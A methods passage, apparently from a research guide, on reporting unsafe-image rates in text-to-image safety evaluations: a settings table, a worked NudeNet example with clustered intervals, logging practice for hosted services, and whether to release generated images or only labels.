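| Prompts and their selection | 1,200 of the 4,703 I2P prompts, drawn at random; none cut off | Selecting prompts by their results biases the rate |
| Seeds and their assignment | 10,000 + 2i + k, for prompt i = 0 to 1,199 and image k = 0 or 1 | Shared seeds add an error that more prompts don't remove |
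| Images per prompt | 2 | Any-of-K rates depend on K |
| Guidance scale and convention | 7.0, where 1 means no guidance | Some papers' 7.0 is the usual 8.0 |
| Sampler | Euler, with no noise added after the start | Stochastic samplers draw extra noise |
| Steps | 28 | Fewer steps may raise the rate slightly |
| Resolution | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Changing the size changes the noise |
| Negative prompt | None | It can work as a safety measure |
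| Detector, threshold and classes | NudeNet 3.4 at 0.6; exposed female breasts, genitalia, buttocks or anus | Each of these can change the rate on the same images |
| Refusals and blank images | No filter; all 2,400 requests gave an image | They change the denominator |
| Estimated quantity | Per-image rate; any-of-2 rate as a secondary result | The two can rank models differently |
| Interval and unit of resampling | 95%, clustered by prompt; detector errors not included | Images from one prompt aren't independent |

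In this study, 998 prompts gave no flagged image, 92 gave one and 110 gave two. The researchers could report the result like this:

"Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated 2,400 images from 1,200 random I2P prompts, using a guidance scale of 7.0 and 28 Euler steps. NudeNet flagged 13.0% of the images (95% interval 11.3% to 14.7%, clustered by prompt)."

The any-of-2 rate is 16.8%, with an interval of 14.7% to 19.0%. Readers can recalculate both intervals and the intraclass correlation of 0.66 from the three prompt counts, so even a paper with no room for anything else should report those counts.

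A study of a safety method should add a row for the method's own settings. Pan and colleagues found that raising one training setting lowered the flagged rates but worsened image quality, so readers can't tell from a method's name alone which settings a study used.

### Hosted systems

Researchers can't report all the generation settings for a commercial image service. The company may rewrite the prompt, filter the result or replace the model without telling anyone, and the service may not accept a seed. The result therefore applies to the product as it was during the test period.

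Researchers can still log a lot:

- the date and time of each request, and the exact model name that the service returns;
- the prompt and every option they sent, including any moderation setting;
- the rewritten prompt, if the service returns it;
- the full response, with separate codes for a refusal, a blank image and a technical error;
- the number of attempts, because some software automatically retries a failed request, which gives a blocked prompt another chance.

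The order of the requests also matters. If researchers run all the violent prompts on Monday and all the sexual ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like a difference between categories. Sending the prompts in random order avoids this. To compare two services, researchers can send each prompt to both at about the same time.

Researchers can check for silent updates by rerunning some of the prompts at the end of the study, but this only catches large changes. With 200 prompts, one image per prompt in each run, an unsafe rate near 15% and a correlation of 0.5 between the runs, the check has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points. A change in the model name or in the wording of refusals may be a more sensitive sign.

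If a service returns a harmless image for a risky prompt, an outsider often can't tell whether the model generated it from that prompt or the company first rewrote the prompt to make it safer. The study can report how often an unsafe image reached the user, but it shouldn't attribute that rate to the model alone.

### Sharing images or only labels

Compiling a record of the generation settings takes perhaps an hour if the software saves them as it runs. Xue and colleagues already keep a file with each image's prompt, category, seed and guidance scale, and they can add the detector's labels to it.

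Releasing the images by default is much harder to justify. It lets other researchers run a new detector or check the labels by hand, and nothing else fully replaces that. But it spreads the harmful material the study was about, some of which may be illegal to share, especially sexual images that resemble children or real people. Storage is a smaller problem, since the 2,400 images in the example would take a few gigabytes.

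A file of per-image labels for the same study would be well under a megabyte. If each row included the prompt number and seed, other researchers could calculate clustered intervals, any-of-k rates and paired comparisons. Adding the detector's scores and body-part classes would let them apply a different threshold or definition of nudity. They still couldn't find false alarms or harm that the detector missed, so the original researchers would have to label a sample by hand and include those labels.

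For an open model, others can regenerate most of the images from the seeds and settings, though different hardware may change a few. They can't do this for a hosted model, so keeping the original images is more important. The best default seems to be to publish the labels and scores, and to give vetted researchers access to the images where that is legal. If the prompts are a working attack, the public file can use prompt numbers instead of the text.
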